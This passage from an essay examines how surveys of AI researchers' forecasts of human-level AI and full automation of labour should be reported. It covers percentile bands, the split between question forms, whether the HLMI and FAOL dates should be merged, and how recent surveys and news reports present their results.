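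Adamczewski's chart for AI Impacts shows the middle half of the individual curves instead. For 2048 the band runs from 1% to 60%, so a quarter of experts gave a chance below 1% and a quarter gave one above 60%. For 2103 it runs from 25% to 100%. A larger survey would locate these limits more precisely but wouldn't bring them closer together. He chose the middle half because a band holding 95% of the curves would cover almost the whole chart.

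Adamczewski's band also has a weakness: it pools HLMI with FAOL and both forms of each question, so some of its width comes from wording. He concedes that a purist might call expert opinion "undefined or unstable" instead of divided. Separate bands for each version of each question would show how much disagreement remains among experts who read the same wording.

Neither band covers the possibility that the experts are wrong as a group. The gap between the two question forms is also far larger than sampling error could explain. A reader who sees only a thin bootstrap band will think the survey pins down the date much better than it does.

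### What a report should include

Adamczewski advises against summarizing the survey with only the year of a 50% chance. He recommends giving two points on the curve, a 20% chance by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103, along with the range spanned by the middle half of experts. For a very short summary, he would drop the range. He also suggests rounding the years to 2050 and 2100, which loses nothing of value.

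Giving 20% and 80% dates is better than giving a single date because it shows that the forecast is spread over decades. But, as the mean and median curves showed, these two dates depend more on the method than the 50% date does. A report that gives them should therefore also name the method, and it may as well include the 50% date.

The shapes of the answers call for some further items:

- **The shares at exactly 0% and exactly 100%, and the number who said "never".** Averages and percentiles can conceal all three. Grace and colleagues did mention unusually many answers of 0% and 100% to a different question, about what had driven past AI progress, and suspected that people had misunderstood it. The timeline questions deserve the same check.
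- **Results for each form of the question.** Grace and colleagues combine the forms in their main results and plot them separately for HLMI in an appendix. AI Impacts, in its methodology FAQ, says it keeps every version of a question because answers have proved sensitive to wording.
- **The answers as people gave them**, before any curve-fitting, with the data available for download. Grace and colleagues have posted anonymised answers and the full questionnaire.
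- **How many answers the team removed, and why.** In 2023 the filters removed about 1,360 of 17,793 answers to the milestone questions (7.6%), mostly because they were incomplete or gave probabilities that fell over time. In 2022 the share was 4.2%. If people who misread the question also tend to give unusual dates, this difference could affect a comparison between the waves.

Here is a summary of the 2023 results along these lines:

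In October 2023, 2,778 authors from six leading AI venues answered a survey, a response rate of 15%. On average, the 1,714 who forecast when machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people gave a 20% chance by 2031, 50% by 2047 and 80% by 2110. For the same probabilities, the 774 who forecast the automation of every occupation gave 2051, about 2110 and after 2800. The average task forecast also varied with the form of the question, reaching 50% in 2040 among people who named dates and in 2057 among people who gave probabilities. The median chance of machines doing every task within 40 years was 50%, but the middle 70% of answers ranged from 10% to 95%. At least half of those asked about the automation of every occupation gave it a 0% chance within ten years.

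This is longer than a headline but fits in a news story. An analyst with the released data could replace "at least half" with the exact share and add the count of "never" answers.

### Should HLMI and FAOL share one headline?

The sample summary reports tasks and occupations separately. Adamczewski would merge them, and says he is moderately confident this is an improvement. He argues that the two questions describe nearly the same event and that most readers will remember only one number. If the survey gives two, people can pick the one that suits them.

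To see which of the two dates people reported, he looked at the first 20 articles that Google Scholar listed as citing the 2023 results. Seven reported at least one date. Six of these gave only the HLMI date, and one gave both the HLMI and FAOL dates.

Seven articles are a small sample, but the pattern probably isn't due to chance. If a coin toss had decided which figure each of the six used, the chance of all six using the same one would be 1 in 32. The pattern is weaker evidence that writers chose the date they liked. The HLMI date comes first in the paper's abstract, and more than twice as many people answered that question, so writers may have just copied the most prominent number.

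Adamczewski also points out an inconsistency in keeping HLMI and FAOL separate. Grace and colleagues already merge the fixed-years and fixed-probabilities forms, whose answers differ by 17 years for HLMI, so any objection to averaging over wording would apply to that merger too.

The first reason not to merge the answers is that the questions differ. One assumes that science continues without disruption, and the other follows questions about jobs. A merged date of 2073 corresponds to no question in the survey, and it hides a 69-year gap that is itself one of the survey's main findings. The two forms of the HLMI question, by contrast, ask about the same event under the same assumption.

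The merged date also depends on an arbitrary choice of weights. Adamczewski weights the two questions equally by resampling the smaller FAOL group. Linear interpolation between the published 20%, 50% and 80% points puts the equally weighted mean curve at 50% around 2080. If every respondent counted equally, the curve would reach 50% around 2068, because more people answered the HLMI question.

I think printing both dates in the same sentence is better than merging them. It takes only a few more words and makes it harder to quote one date without the other. A future wave could test the cause of the gap between the dates by asking some respondents about HLMI after the questions on jobs, and by giving some the FAOL question with the assumption about science.

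### What recent surveys report

Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) gives both the HLMI and FAOL dates for the ESPAI wave published in September 2026 and explains that the gap between them may come partly from the definitions and wording. The table compares that account with the headline results of two other recent surveys, the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel and a February 2026 survey of 59 leaders in AI safety and existential risk.

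| | ESPAI, December 2024, in Portfolio's account | Forecasting Research Institute panel | AI safety leaders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Points on the curve | 50% | 25%, 50% and 75%, if it happens before 2100 | 25% and 50% |
| Spread between respondents | not given | not in the headline medians | middle half and full range |
| Late or "never" answers | not given | 80% chance before 2100 | latest 50% date is 2045 |
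| Form of the answers | both forms combined | dates, plus one probability | dates only |

Portfolio treats the survey's question about human extinction or permanent disempowerment differently, reporting a mean of 18.3% and a median of 10%. It also pools three versions of the question and reports that 51% of researchers gave a probability of at least 10% and 26% gave at least 25%. Similar shares for dates, such as the share of researchers who expect HLMI before 2035, would be just as easy to understand.

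Portfolio also notes that the answers were more than 18 months old at publication. Since the forecast date for HLMI became five years earlier between October 2023 and December 2024, a summary should give both the survey and publication dates.

The survey of AI safety leaders comes closest to following the advice on reporting disagreement. It defined artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that can fully automate more than 90% of the roles in the 2025 economy. The median date for a 50% chance of AGI was 2033, and the mean was 2034. The middle half of the dates ran from 2031 to 2036, and the full range from 2027 to 2045. Twenty-two percent of respondents gave at least a 50% chance of AGI by 2030, and 73% did so by 2035.

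The mean and median are close because nobody gave a very late date. The respondents already worked on risks from AI, and someone who expects AGI in 2150 is less likely to choose that work. The definition is also less demanding than FAOL. So the survey is not evidence that AI researchers in general have come to agree on the 2030s.

Even here, the spread between respondents leaves out each person's own uncertainty. Among the 48 who also gave a date for a 25% chance, the median was 2030. If a typical respondent's uncertainty is symmetrical in ratios, 25% at four years and 50% at seven imply 75% at about 12 years, or 2038. The middle half of that respondent's forecast would then run from 2030 to 2038, wider than the range from 2031 to 2036 between respondents. A reader who took the published range as the likely window for AGI would be more confident than the respondents were.

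In an October 2026 poll of 103 researchers by the news site Cybernews, 22.3% said that AGI already exists and 3.9% said that it can't be achieved, according to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*. Another 24.3% expected it within two years and 19.4% in three to five years. Even if all the remaining answers are counted as later than five years, the median answer is three to five years. Reporting only the median would leave out the fact that more than a fifth of respondents think AGI already exists.
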